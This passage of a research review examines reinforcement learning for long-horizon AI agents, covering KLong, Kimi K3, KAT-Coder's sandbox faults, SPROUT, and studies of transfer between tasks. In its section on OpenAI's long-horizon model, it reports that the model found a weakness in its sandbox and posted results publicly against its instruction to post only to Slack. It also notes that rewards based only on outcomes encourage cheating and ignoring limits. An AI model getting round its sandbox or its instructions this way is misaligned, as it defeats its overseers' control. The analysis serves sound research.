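| General supervised training | 38.63 | |
| Imitation of long attempts | 55.92 | +17.29 |
| RL with a two-hour limit | 57.29 | +1.37 |
| RL with a four-hour limit | 58.65 | +1.36 |
| RL with a six-hour limit | 62.59 | +3.94 |

Imitation therefore supplied 72% of the total gain, and RL supplied the remaining 6.67 points. Imitation also lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733, and from an hour and a half to almost nine hours, so part of what the model learned may have been to keep going. The team doesn't compare this with training on the same demonstrations without splitting them into overlapping pieces, so the gain from imitation may come more from the demonstrations than from the splitting.

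The model gave up early after general training, which supporters of the long-run-training view can cite as evidence. But that training was also imitation, so KLong doesn't test whether RL on short problems would have made the model persist. The experiment also shows that a model can learn a good deal about long work by copying a competent example rather than from long-run outcomes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 69.75 on the same papers, must have acquired its ability in some other way.

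RL helped most when the time limit was longest, which is consistent with models learning something extra from longer episodes. But each stage also added more training, and the team reports no run with the same amount of training at the two-hour limit. With only 20 papers, the first two gains are also too small to be strong evidence.

Liu, Ma and colleagues say that KLong's skill generalizes to four other benchmarks. Their baseline is the model already trained on Claude's attempts, so the comparison measures only the effect of RL.

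| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing bugs in real software | 304 of 500 | 314 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, command-line work | 7 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| SEC-bench, software security | 15 of 300 | 23 of 300 |
| MLE-bench, machine-learning competitions (results above the median) | 5 of 22 | 6 of 22 |

All the changes are in the right direction, but small. If the results before and after RL were independent samples, none of the first three differences would exceed 1.5 standard errors. On MLE-bench, the model won a gold medal after RL in a competition where it had previously been above the median, but it no longer won bronze in another. More importantly, these comparisons leave out the stage that would show how far nine-hour demonstrations of research improved the model at other work.

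### From Kimi-Researcher to Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had reported much larger gains from RL alone in *Kimi-Researcher* (2025). Its agent answers difficult questions with a search engine, a text browser and a tool for running code. The agent averaged 23 reasoning steps per task and explored more than 200 web addresses. Its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, and Moonshot AI credits almost all of this gain to RL. Some of it may come from learning to use the tools at all, as in the earlier experiments with a Python interpreter.

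The reward depended on the final answer. For a correct attempt of T steps, step i received:

r × γ^(T − i)

Here r is the outcome reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.95, the first action in a correct 20-step attempt would get about 38% of the reward, and the first action in a correct 50-step attempt about 8%. Moonshot AI wanted the agent to reach an answer in fewer steps, which makes sense for search. In a business, this rule would give almost no credit to an early decision whose benefits came months later.

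The main obstacle to longer episodes was the context window. An agent that keeps every document it opens can fill it within ten rounds. Moonshot AI added a mechanism that keeps important information and discards the rest, which let a single attempt continue for more than 50 rounds. In an early test, a model trained with this mechanism used 30% more rounds and performed better.

Moonshot AI broadened the training for its next models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a stage of RL in real and synthetic environments and a large-scale process for generating synthetic examples of agent work. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced a system in which the model splits a complex task into sub-problems for several agents to work on in parallel. This can get more work done without lengthening any one chain of steps, but it helps less when each decision depends on the result of the last, as most decisions do when running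 a shop for a year.

By July 2026, the company was training on a much larger scale. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's outside account of the company's technical report, states that training and evaluation together created 51,219,741 sandboxes from about 1.5 million different starting images. That is roughly ten times the number of attempts in R1-Zero's run. Because the total includes evaluation and doesn't separate short tasks from long ones, it can't be used to work out how many training episodes lasted for hours.

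Keeping so many sandboxed environments running takes a lot of computing resources, and most of them spend their time waiting for the model. Its computation can take up about 98% of a sandbox's lifetime. Moonshot AI's system can save a sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. When a set fraction of the attempts in a round has finished, the system pauses the others and continues them in the next round. A slow attempt therefore doesn't delay the update, but its earlier turns come from an older version of the model than its later ones. The training method has to limit the error this causes.

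The system can also copy a sandbox at the end of an attempt and grade the copy, so that running the tests doesn't alter the original. The designers assumed the model would try to cheat. In tasks where the model must write faster code for graphics chips, for example, the scoring penalizes solutions that store earlier inputs or reduce numerical precision.

Moonshot AI didn't train the released model directly on all these tasks by RL. It trained nine separate models, one for each combination of three areas (general work, agent tasks and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then used them to teach a single final model. The final model makes its own attempts, and for every token it writes, the reward is approximately:

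log (teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token)

If the teacher gives a token a 40% chance and the student gives it 10%, the reward is log 4, or about +1.39. The reward is negative when the student gives a token a higher chance than the teacher does, and a cap limits extreme values. Because every token earns a reward, the student gets feedback thousands of times in an episode instead of once at the end. As with KLong, this feedback comes from a model that already has the skill, though K3's teachers learned it through the company's own RL.

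According to codepointer, the company has disclosed these methods. The benchmark scores, such as 42.0% on SWE-Marathon compared with 35.0% for Claude Fable 5, are the company's own claims. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, ranked K3 close behind the leading closed models overall. But the published figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the long episodes contributed.

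### Faults in the environment

Long episodes also give the environment more chances to fail. While training the previous version of its programming agent, KAT-Coder-V2.5, the KwaiKAT Team saw rewards rise slowly and runs collapse, and at first blamed the RL algorithm (*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). An audit then found that about 16% of early attempts contained at least one sandbox fault. In the worst cases, one fault left the model with blank results for about 40 steps.

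The machines' disks were nearly full, so sandboxes started slowly and 6% to 7% of attempts timed out. Wrong system settings made the test programs give incorrect verdicts, both false passes and false failures, on a similar share of samples.

A 6% error rate in the verdicts is very harmful when success is rare. Suppose a model solves 5% of its tasks and 6% of verdicts are reversed. Out of 1,000 attempts, 47 successes and 57 failures get a reward, so more than half of the attempts that the update reinforces are failures. After repairs, the share of attempts with sandbox faults fell below 2%, and collapses became about a tenth as common.

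Another fault came from converting text back into tokens. A model produces tokens, but a harness usually passes ordinary text back and forth. When the software converts that text back into tokens for training, it can split a word differently from the way the model did, so the update adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. In tasks of about 200 turns, this mismatch occurred in roughly 40% of samples until the team bypassed the conversion.

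The KwaiKAT Team also found GRPO poorly suited to such long episodes. A harness may compress the history or hand part of a job to another agent, so one session produces several training samples with different beginnings and the same result. This makes it unclear which samples the group average should include. The team instead used proximal policy optimization, an older method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from any point in an episode. If the critic's prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after an edit to the code, that edit gets credit even though the task isn't finished.

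During training only, this critic also receives the final result, the test outcomes and later turns, which should make its estimates more accurate. It must not just output the final score at every step, though, because its prediction would then never change and no action would get any credit. The team combined the critic with partial credit for finding the right files and passing some of the tests.

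The supply of training tasks was another bottleneck. To turn a code repository into a task, a program has to install the software and run its tests reliably, and the team's first attempts succeeded only 16.5% of the time. Better automation raised this to 57.2% and produced over 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. Programmers had already written the code and tests in those repositories, but nobody has a comparable stock of businesses that a model can restart and run again.

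### Reusing failed attempts

Even in a reliable sandbox, a long attempt can go wrong near the end and receive no reward. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to save the useful part of such attempts. The system stores the sandbox's files and the model's context after every turn. If an attempt fails, the model reads the test results, picks an earlier point and tries a different continuation from there.

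Each training group contains eight attempts. Two start from the beginning, and three continuations branch from each of them. If both original attempts fail, the model uses the test results to choose where to branch and writes a new first action for each continuation. The update rewards the continuations that succeed, but the training text leaves out the test results and the advice based on them. This is meant to teach the model to make the correction without being told what went wrong.

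Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, in this way and compared it with ordinary GRPO on the same programming tasks.

| Training (success in %) | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.7 | 37.2 | 49.4 | |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 33.6 | 39.3 | 3.77 |
| SPROUT | 84.3 | 40.7 | 64.0 | 2.28 |

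All three benchmarks involve long programming or command-line tasks. On DeepSWE, the untrained model averaged about 148 steps and 17 million tokens per task. GRPO improved the model on one benchmark and made it worse on the other two, so long episodes alone didn't guarantee better long-horizon performance. The DeepSWE differences are about four tasks out of 113 in each direction. The ten-point loss on Terminal-Bench is harder to attribute to chance, but it could come from this run's settings or from a general weakness in GRPO.

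At 3.77 hours per step, R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would take about four and a half years. Training on long tasks therefore has to use far fewer steps or much more hardware per step.

Experiments that collected attempts without training the model indicate why SPROUT helps. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full method solved 85.8% of DeepSWE tasks, compared with 42.5% for a single attempt. It solved only 49.6% when the system returned the model to the chosen point without suggesting a new action, and 53.1% when the model learned that the attempt had failed but couldn't see which tests had failed. Saving earlier work helped mainly when combined with a detailed account of the mistake. A failed test report can contain much more than the one bit in a pass or fail, so SPROUT partly avoids the information limit on outcome rewards. That detail is missing when the outcome is a single figure, such as a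 year's profit.

### Working across several context windows

SPROUT and KLong both have to restore or cut a long history. OpenAI has trained a model to continue after its harness compresses the history, but has published very little about the training. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls it OpenAI's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". When the window is nearly full, the harness removes much of the history, keeps what seems most important, and gives the model a fresh window. It repeats this process, called compaction, until the task is finished, which lets the model work over millions of tokens.

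OpenAI also says the training covered real software work, such as writing and reviewing code changes. It doesn't disclose the length of the training episodes, the reward, or whether the model learned to write the compressed history itself. The last point matters because a model could learn to use a summary without learning to write a good one. If the task is running a shop, a good summary in March would have to mention the unpaid invoice that will cause trouble in June. If training rewards only the final result across several windows, it has to assign some of the credit for that result to the summary. *Reasoning Cache* could largely avoid this difficulty because its tasks were mathematical.

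OpenAI reports that the model worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The Decoder noted that the company gave no details of those tasks. The new model also beat its predecessor on three programming benchmarks, including SWE-Lancer, where it scored 79.9% and its predecessor scored 66.3%. But it ran at a higher reasoning-effort setting, so the improvement can't be attributed to training across context windows alone.

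### What long runs exposed at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI reported problems with a later model that it had trained for long-running tasks, the internal model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts. When OpenAI trained the model specifically to remember them, it stayed within its instructions for longer. OpenAI doesn't give the method or the size of the improvement.

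This is evidence against a strong form of the general-skills view. The company's models had presumably had a lot of RL on short problems, and this one could work productively for a very long time, but it needed separate training to keep track of instructions. Short problems give little practice at this because the instructions are usually only a few pages back, and few of them forbid anything. The model's existing training for long tasks didn't supply the ability either. That isn't surprising if the reward depended on solving the problem, since a model can lose track of a restriction and still reach the right answer.

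The model's persistence also caused a problem when it met restrictions in its sandbox. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user, while this one often kept looking for a way around them. In one evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

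Long-task training may have produced the persistence. KLong's jump from an hour and a half to nearly nine hours shows that training on long work can do this, but OpenAI doesn't say what its training consisted of, and the model may also have been more capable in other ways. The incident does show that persistence and judgment about when to stop can develop separately. Rewarding the final result encourages a model to try again after a failure, which helps with a hard proof but is harmful when the obstacle is a restriction the user wants the model to respect.

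The distinction would matter in the vending business too. An owner might tell the model in January never to order more than $500 of stock without permission. In September, the model would still have to remember the limit, recognize that a supplier's special offer doesn't cancel it, and accept a lower profit if the owner refuses permission. A training reward based only on the year's final balance would favour a model that ignored the limit whenever doing so increased the balance.

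## Whether training on agent tasks carries over to longer and different work

Training on multi-hour tasks is expensive and prone to faults, but laboratories may not need much of it if training on agent tasks of moderate length also makes a model better at much longer ones. They could then stop lengthening episodes at a point they can afford. Such transfer would support a weaker form of the general-skills view, in which training on mathematics isn't enough but training on a few thousand well-chosen tasks with tools might be.

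### From coding tasks to multi-hour builds

The most direct test comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training tasks to AI laboratories. In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues at Surge reported training Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model from Moonshot AI, for one pass through 1,700 tasks. Of these, 1,000 required changing an existing code repository and 700 required producing a result in a command-line environment. Each of the 108 training steps used 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, for about 14,000 attempts in total. The reward gave partial credit but fell to zero if an attempt broke an existing feature.

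The team then tested the model on six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | How it differs from the training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Same format | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Unfamiliar harness | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
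| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Builds that last for hours, unfamiliar harness | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The most relevant test here is SWE-Marathon, whose tasks require building complete systems, such as a copy of a commercial product or a new version of a software library. A model may work for up to ten hours, and experts estimate that the largest tasks would take a person 400 hours. Nothing in the training was on that scale. The model completed one of the 20 tasks before training and five afterwards.

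Four extra tasks are weak evidence on their own, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 42. The evidence that the model improved in general is much stronger. Counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one benchmark, gains this large across the remaining five would appear less than once in a thousand comparisons if training had made no difference. However, two of the starting scores come from public leaderboards. When Mehta and colleagues ran the original model on DeepSWE, it scored 26.5% instead of 31.0%, so differences of a few points between runs are normal.

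### Near misses

To find out what training had changed, the team compared the original and trained models' attempts at the same tasks. Most of the original model's failed attempts on DeepSWE came close to succeeding. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of failed attempts left all existing features working.

One task listed 20 requirements for an addition to FastAPI, a framework for building web services. The original model built nearly all of it but put two functions in the wrong place, so it passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the task. The trained model put the functions where the specification asked for them and passed all 137. On a SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a file decompressor with no working copy to compare it with. It first wrote a compressor to compress its own test files, so that it could check that the decompressor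 restored them.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned to finish work, and they attribute this to the training tasks. The model never saw the tests that graded the requested behaviour, so it had to decide what to check, and it lost part of the reward for each requirement it dropped. This explanation is plausible, but the team read pairs in which the original model had failed and the trained one had succeeded, so almost any difference between the two would look like an improvement.

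Training also shortened the model's median attempt on DeepSWE from 150 steps to 98, so the gain didn't come simply from working longer. KLong's training, by contrast, had made attempts much longer.

Making fewer mistakes should help more on longer tasks. If any single mistake ruins a task, the rise on DeepSWE from 31.0% to 43.4% corresponds to about 29% fewer mistakes. The same reduction would raise a 5% success rate to about 12%, or two or three of SWE-Marathon's 20 tasks. The actual result of five is higher, but luck could explain the difference. So the model may just have become more careful, as the general-skills view would predict, without learning anything specific to long projects, such as how to plan them.

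### From office work to software

Two months earlier, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested whether training in one field improves performance in another. They trained Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model improved on two software benchmarks and on other work with tools.

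| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks left out of training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench, helping users in retail, banking and similar settings | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4, calling functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, changing software | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 |

Surge AI compares the trained model to a junior engineer who spends a year planning weddings and returns better at reviewing code. Both jobs require tracking how one change affects everything else. One office task allowed only second-year courses. The original model noted the rule and identified a first-year statistics course that broke it, but later chose that course while fixing an overloaded semester. The trained model kept to the rule and moved a different course. On a software task, the original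 model wrote correct code and then undid part of it to satisfy an outdated test, while the trained model recognized that the test was outdated.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, looked for the same change across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The share of attempts in which the model ran a standard test program rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. It looked things up about as often as before, but 14.3% of what it retrieved was repeated material, down from 22.5%. None of these changes was directly rewarded.

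The paper also reports that 77 of these tasks went from failure to success. The net gain was only about 42 tasks, so the trained model must have failed about 35 that the original model had solved. A split of 77 to 35 is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the detailed analysis covers only the 77, so it doesn't show whether the model failed the other 35 because of its new habits, for instance by making a smaller change that left something out.

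Several parts of the training could have produced the gains. Before RL, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, and it may have learned to test its work from those examples. KLong gained more from this kind of imitation than from RL. The office tools also included a command line, which is the main tool in both software benchmarks. An attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn a reward of up to 0.40 for calling tools, using several different ones and ending normally. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model attempting and finishing more tasks. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the experiments that would separate these explanations.

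Surge has a commercial reason to report that its tasks teach general skills, and each study relies on a single training run. More important for the question of length, both models were released products that had already been through their developers' own post-training. Moonshot AI, for example, had trained earlier Kimi models on agent work. So neither study shows that a model trained only on short problems could do multi-hour work after a small amount of practice on moderate-length tasks.

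There is no comparison run that used the same amount of computation on short tasks. Such a run might do better than expected. In earlier work from Surge that Mehta and colleagues cite, training on single requests with many constraints raised a model's score for retaining instructions across a conversation by 22.1 points. The training episodes were shorter than those conversations, although the conversations were far shorter than the runs on which OpenAI's model failed to retain its instructions.

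### Training in one environment and testing in another

Independent experiments with smaller models found much less transfer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model in each of five environments and tested every copy in all five. Three of the environments are the simulated shop (WebShop), crafting game (TextCraft) and household (ALFWorld) from the experiments on partial progress. In the other two, the model answers questions with a search engine (SearchQA) or follows instructions in a simple grid world (BabyAI).

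| Trained on (scores in %) | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

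On average, RL raised a model's score by 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and by 3.4 points in the others. The largest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, because training on SearchQA taught the model a search skill that is useful in both. In its WebShop attempts, the original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box. The model trained on SearchQA had learned to search for the important details and pick them out of a long page of results.

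Training in BabyAI, by contrast, cut the WebShop score by nearly two-thirds. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the model came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. This can't be the whole explanation, because a 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training. Still, a model could plausibly learn to rely on help from its training environment and do worse where that help is missing. Training in a vending simulation that listed every sensible order might have the same effect.

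Harder tasks were a much smaller obstacle than a new environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached after training on hard tasks. Once the model had learned how the shop worked, it could use that knowledge for harder purchases. These results suggest that a model trained to run a business in one simulation would do better in harder years of that simulation but might gain little when working with another company's inventory system.

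A laboratory can respond by adding more environments. When Xi and colleagues trained the WebShop model further on TextCraft, it scored slightly higher on TextCraft than a model trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. Both approaches give the model experience in more environments, but neither solves the problem of environments the laboratory didn't think to include.

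The trained models also tended to become overconfident. In every environment, confirmation bias accounted for more than 10% of the errors that Xi and colleagues classified. In these cases, the model stuck to its first idea without checking it. Surge's models, by contrast, became more likely to test their work. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but Surge's tasks had many separate requirements, which gave the model good reason to check each one.

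### Clutter and difficulty

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses rather than small gains outside the training environment. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck). They first used supervised training to give the model some ability in all four. RL in any one of them then lowered its success rate in each of the other three.

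Xi and colleagues' models may have lost less because they had learned less about the test environments beforehand. Liu and colleagues' model had already trained in some of its test environments, so RL in other environments could erase what it had learned there. The two teams also used different base models, which could matter as much.

The size of the loss depended on where the model trained. The last two columns below give the properties that Liu and colleagues think explain the differences.

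| Trained on | Average change in the other three (points) | Characters in a typical observation | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

On this account, the amount of text in an observation matters because a model has to learn to find the relevant part of a long description. Planning matters because a simple pattern can't solve a task that demands it. In WebShop, a model can go through the products until one matches, while in Sokoban a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Realism seems to matter less. Training on an abstract puzzle preserved more ability in SciWorld than training on a simulated household did, although the household tasks look much more like laboratory work.

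Training on SciWorld also produced the smallest gain in the training environment, so the SciWorld model might have forgotten less only because it had learned less. Liu and colleagues checked this by training longer on SciWorld and Sokoban. The Sokoban model's gain on Sokoban rose from 36 to 68 points, more than the ALFWorld model's 61-point gain on ALFWorld, and it still kept more of its other abilities than the ALFWorld model did.

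With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking, so the researchers changed one property directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the model might read that a monitor in the room showed a shopping page. The task and the reward stayed the same. After WebShop training with the added text, the model's success rate in ALFWorld was 25.8%, compared with 17.0% without it and 21.9% before RL. Most of the other effects were smaller. Across nine comparisons, the model did better with the added text in seven, the same in one and slightly worse in one, but in eight of the nine it remained below its level before RL.

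Irrelevant text makes observations longer without making the world more complex, so the experiment mainly shows the value of learning to ignore things. Nie and colleagues' experiment with hidden tables supports the same conclusion. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also reports that ordinary RL on 8,000 coding tasks had trouble improving performance on long-context work outside coding and sometimes made it worse. When 1,000 exercises built from pairs of contrasting contexts replaced some of the coding tasks, results improved on all five benchmarks. A model that had run a vending business for six months would have many records irrelevant to the current order, and training on exercises without irrelevant text wouldn't prepare it to ignore them.

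Letting the model reason in writing before each action also protected its other abilities. The Sokoban model gained 61 points on Sokoban without written reasoning and 36 with it, but its success rate in ALFWorld fell to 9.2% without reasoning, compared with 20.0% with it. Choosing by training score alone would therefore have favored the version that did worse in ALFWorld. A model that goes straight to an action can learn a shortcut that works only in the training environment.

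All these environments are far simpler than a business. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) criticizes earlier agent-training research for relying mostly on simplified text simulators, which often lack the many constraints and long attempts of real planning tasks. This criticism applies to both of these studies, which also used much smaller models than Surge did. Larger models may transfer more of what they learn.

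### Whether longer training tasks help

Liu and colleagues' measure of attempt length mostly reflects how often the model failed, because they counted every failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum. At the model's tested success rates, failures alone account for about 43 of the 44 steps in Sokoban's average and 39 of the 42 in ALFWorld's. So although their figures seem to suggest that longer attempts transfer better, they are better evidence for training on tasks that the model often fails than for training on long ones.

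Xi and colleagues' results show no clear effect of length either. They allowed 5 turns per training attempt in SearchQA and 30 in ALFWorld. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on SearchQA raised scores elsewhere by an average of 5.9 points, and training on ALFWorld raised them by 3.1. For the smaller model, the two gains were about equal.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, varied the length of the training examples while keeping the tasks the same. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's command-line work, cutting off each example after a fixed number of tokens. They then gave the model eight attempts at each benchmark task.

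| Length of training examples (tokens) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 10 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 22 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 35 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 51 |

The early part of an example rarely shows what to do after a failed command, so models trained on the shortest examples ended their attempts too soon. Longer examples taught models more about recovering from errors. Extending the examples beyond 12,000 tokens improved the model very little, and its successful attempts took more steps. Dang and colleagues explain that the later parts of attempts vary more, so the model sees fewer examples of each situation. They got better results by training first on the shorter beginnings and then on only half of the longer continuations, the half that the model already rated most probable. This produced 122 successful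 attempts in 23% less time than training on all the 16,000-token examples. The experiment used imitation rather than RL, so the best length for RL could be different.

RL training can fail when the limit on the length of each attempt is too short. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes training a search agent with a context limit of 64,000 tokens instead of 128,000. So many attempts hit the limit before finishing that the agent stopped searching properly and began to produce short, incomplete attempts, and its reward fell almost to zero. But a longer limit isn't always better. In *Elastic Horizon*, a fixed limit of 50 rounds helped on tasks that required several apps but made training unstable on a function-calling benchmark whose tasks needed less interaction.

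The training tasks that transferred best also exercised a skill that the new work needed, contained irrelevant information, and were hard enough that the model couldn't rely on a simple pattern. Surge's tasks rewarded the model for meeting many separate requirements without showing it the tests. Variety probably helps too. When Surge's researchers trained the office model on the same 363 tasks a second and third time, it got worse, which they attribute to overfitting.

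Longer training tasks help when shorter ones can't include the practice a model needs. A model can't learn to recover from an error if the episode ends before the error causes trouble, and Nie and colleagues' four-step chains never became as cluttered as a sixteen-step one. Once episodes include these situations, there is only weak evidence that making them longer helps, at least for work that takes hours. On this reasoning, a simulated month could teach a model running a vending business to handle late deliveries, disputed invoices and a crowded inbox, but not to save cash in summer for a slow winter, because the simulation would end before winter.

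## Goals that cannot be checked quickly or replayed

A laboratory can extend a simulation from a month to a year, so it could give a model practice at saving cash for the winter if it paid for the computation. Nobody can replay a real company's January with the same customers and competitors, and by the time a decision shows its results, many other things have affected them too.

These examples show that the difficulty of checking a result is separate from whether a model can try again from the same starting point.

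| Task | How anyone checks the result | Can a model repeat it from the same start? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problem with a boxed answer | A program, within seconds | Yes |
| Simulated vending business | A program, at the end of the simulated year | Yes |
| Written mathematical proof | An expert reader | Yes |
| Order on a real shopping website | Easily, by looking at the order | Only a few times |
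| Memo for a company's board | Professional judgment | Yes, but not the board's decision or its effects |
| Election campaign | An exact vote count, after months | No |

An election has a clearer result than a memo. It is hard to train on because it comes late and happens once.

### Patel's argument from computer use

In his essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, focuses on goals that cannot be replayed. He describes the laboratories as betting that training on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of environments, will produce general problem-solving skills, with which a model could make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Their bet is a very large-scale version of the general-skills view.

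Patel's doubts start with computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen. The results are easy to check, since an item on a shopping site either got ordered or didn't, but he thinks progress has been much slower than in mathematics and code. He attributes the difference to "grindability", a laboratory's ability to run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that always starts in the same state and follows the same rules. A laboratory can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository and ask each to add the same feature, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout.

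Identical copies matter because group-relative training compares attempts at the same task. If every attempt starts from the same state, differences in score mostly reflect what the model did. The comparison is much less informative when one attempt takes place during a recession and another during a boom. A critic network, like the one the KwaiKAT Team used, can estimate the expected score in each situation, but it also needs many episodes to learn from.

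Patel applies the argument to building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. In each case the model has to act in the real world, the result may take months or years, and nobody can vary its actions a thousand times to find out which one worked. He acknowledges that RL researchers already know this as the problem of environments that change and can't be reset. He concludes that models will need to learn from small amounts of ambiguous experience. He estimates that during training they do this about a millionth as efficiently as a person.

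### What has happened to computer use

The general point about companies and elections doesn't depend on the computer-use example, which is weaker. Patel grants other reasons for the slow progress in computer use. Pre-training includes much less good image and video data than text, and video fills the context window faster. Computer use differs from coding in all these ways at once, so its slower progress alone can't show that the difficulty of replaying tasks was the cause.

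How slowly computer use improved is also debatable. OSWorld tests AI on desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls a score of perhaps 15% when his company first released computer use in late 2024, and 65% to 70% by early 2026. In June 2026, the month of Patel's essay, the best score was 83.4%, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that he had expected computer use to be a little better by then, but called the shortfall "a sort of temporary lapse."

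Models did worse on longer tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expense claim by finding receipts, matching them to bank and email records, and responding to a new message that changes the claim. At the benchmark's release, the best model completed only 20.6% of the tasks, though it earned 54.8% of the partial credit. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that models handled individual screens well but lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. Models had similar trouble with the programming and office tasks that Surge used, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from long tasks in general.

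Scores then rose quickly. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a later leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5 as completing 44.3% of tasks and earning 77.7% partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for the model of that name, but this is a partial-credit score and isn't comparable with the 44.3%. Steel.dev, which collects such figures, lists a release of the benchmark dated August 2026, so some of the rise since June may come from changes to the tasks.

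Patel expected computer use to improve greatly once models could write accurate copies of common applications. Such work had started before his essay appeared. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding model received screenshots of a real site, wrote a working copy, tested it in a browser and fixed the differences. *CUA-Gym* (2026) gives the same reasons as Patel for avoiding real websites, which require logins, limit the number of requests and can't be reset. Many agents can use its copied mail program at once, each with its own inbox, and a laboratory can start them all with the same backlog of messages. Agents build and correct the copies in *CUA-Gym* without human help. For *Fara-1.5* (2026), people reviewed a coding agent's copies over several rounds because early versions had buttons that did nothing. This process produced six environments.

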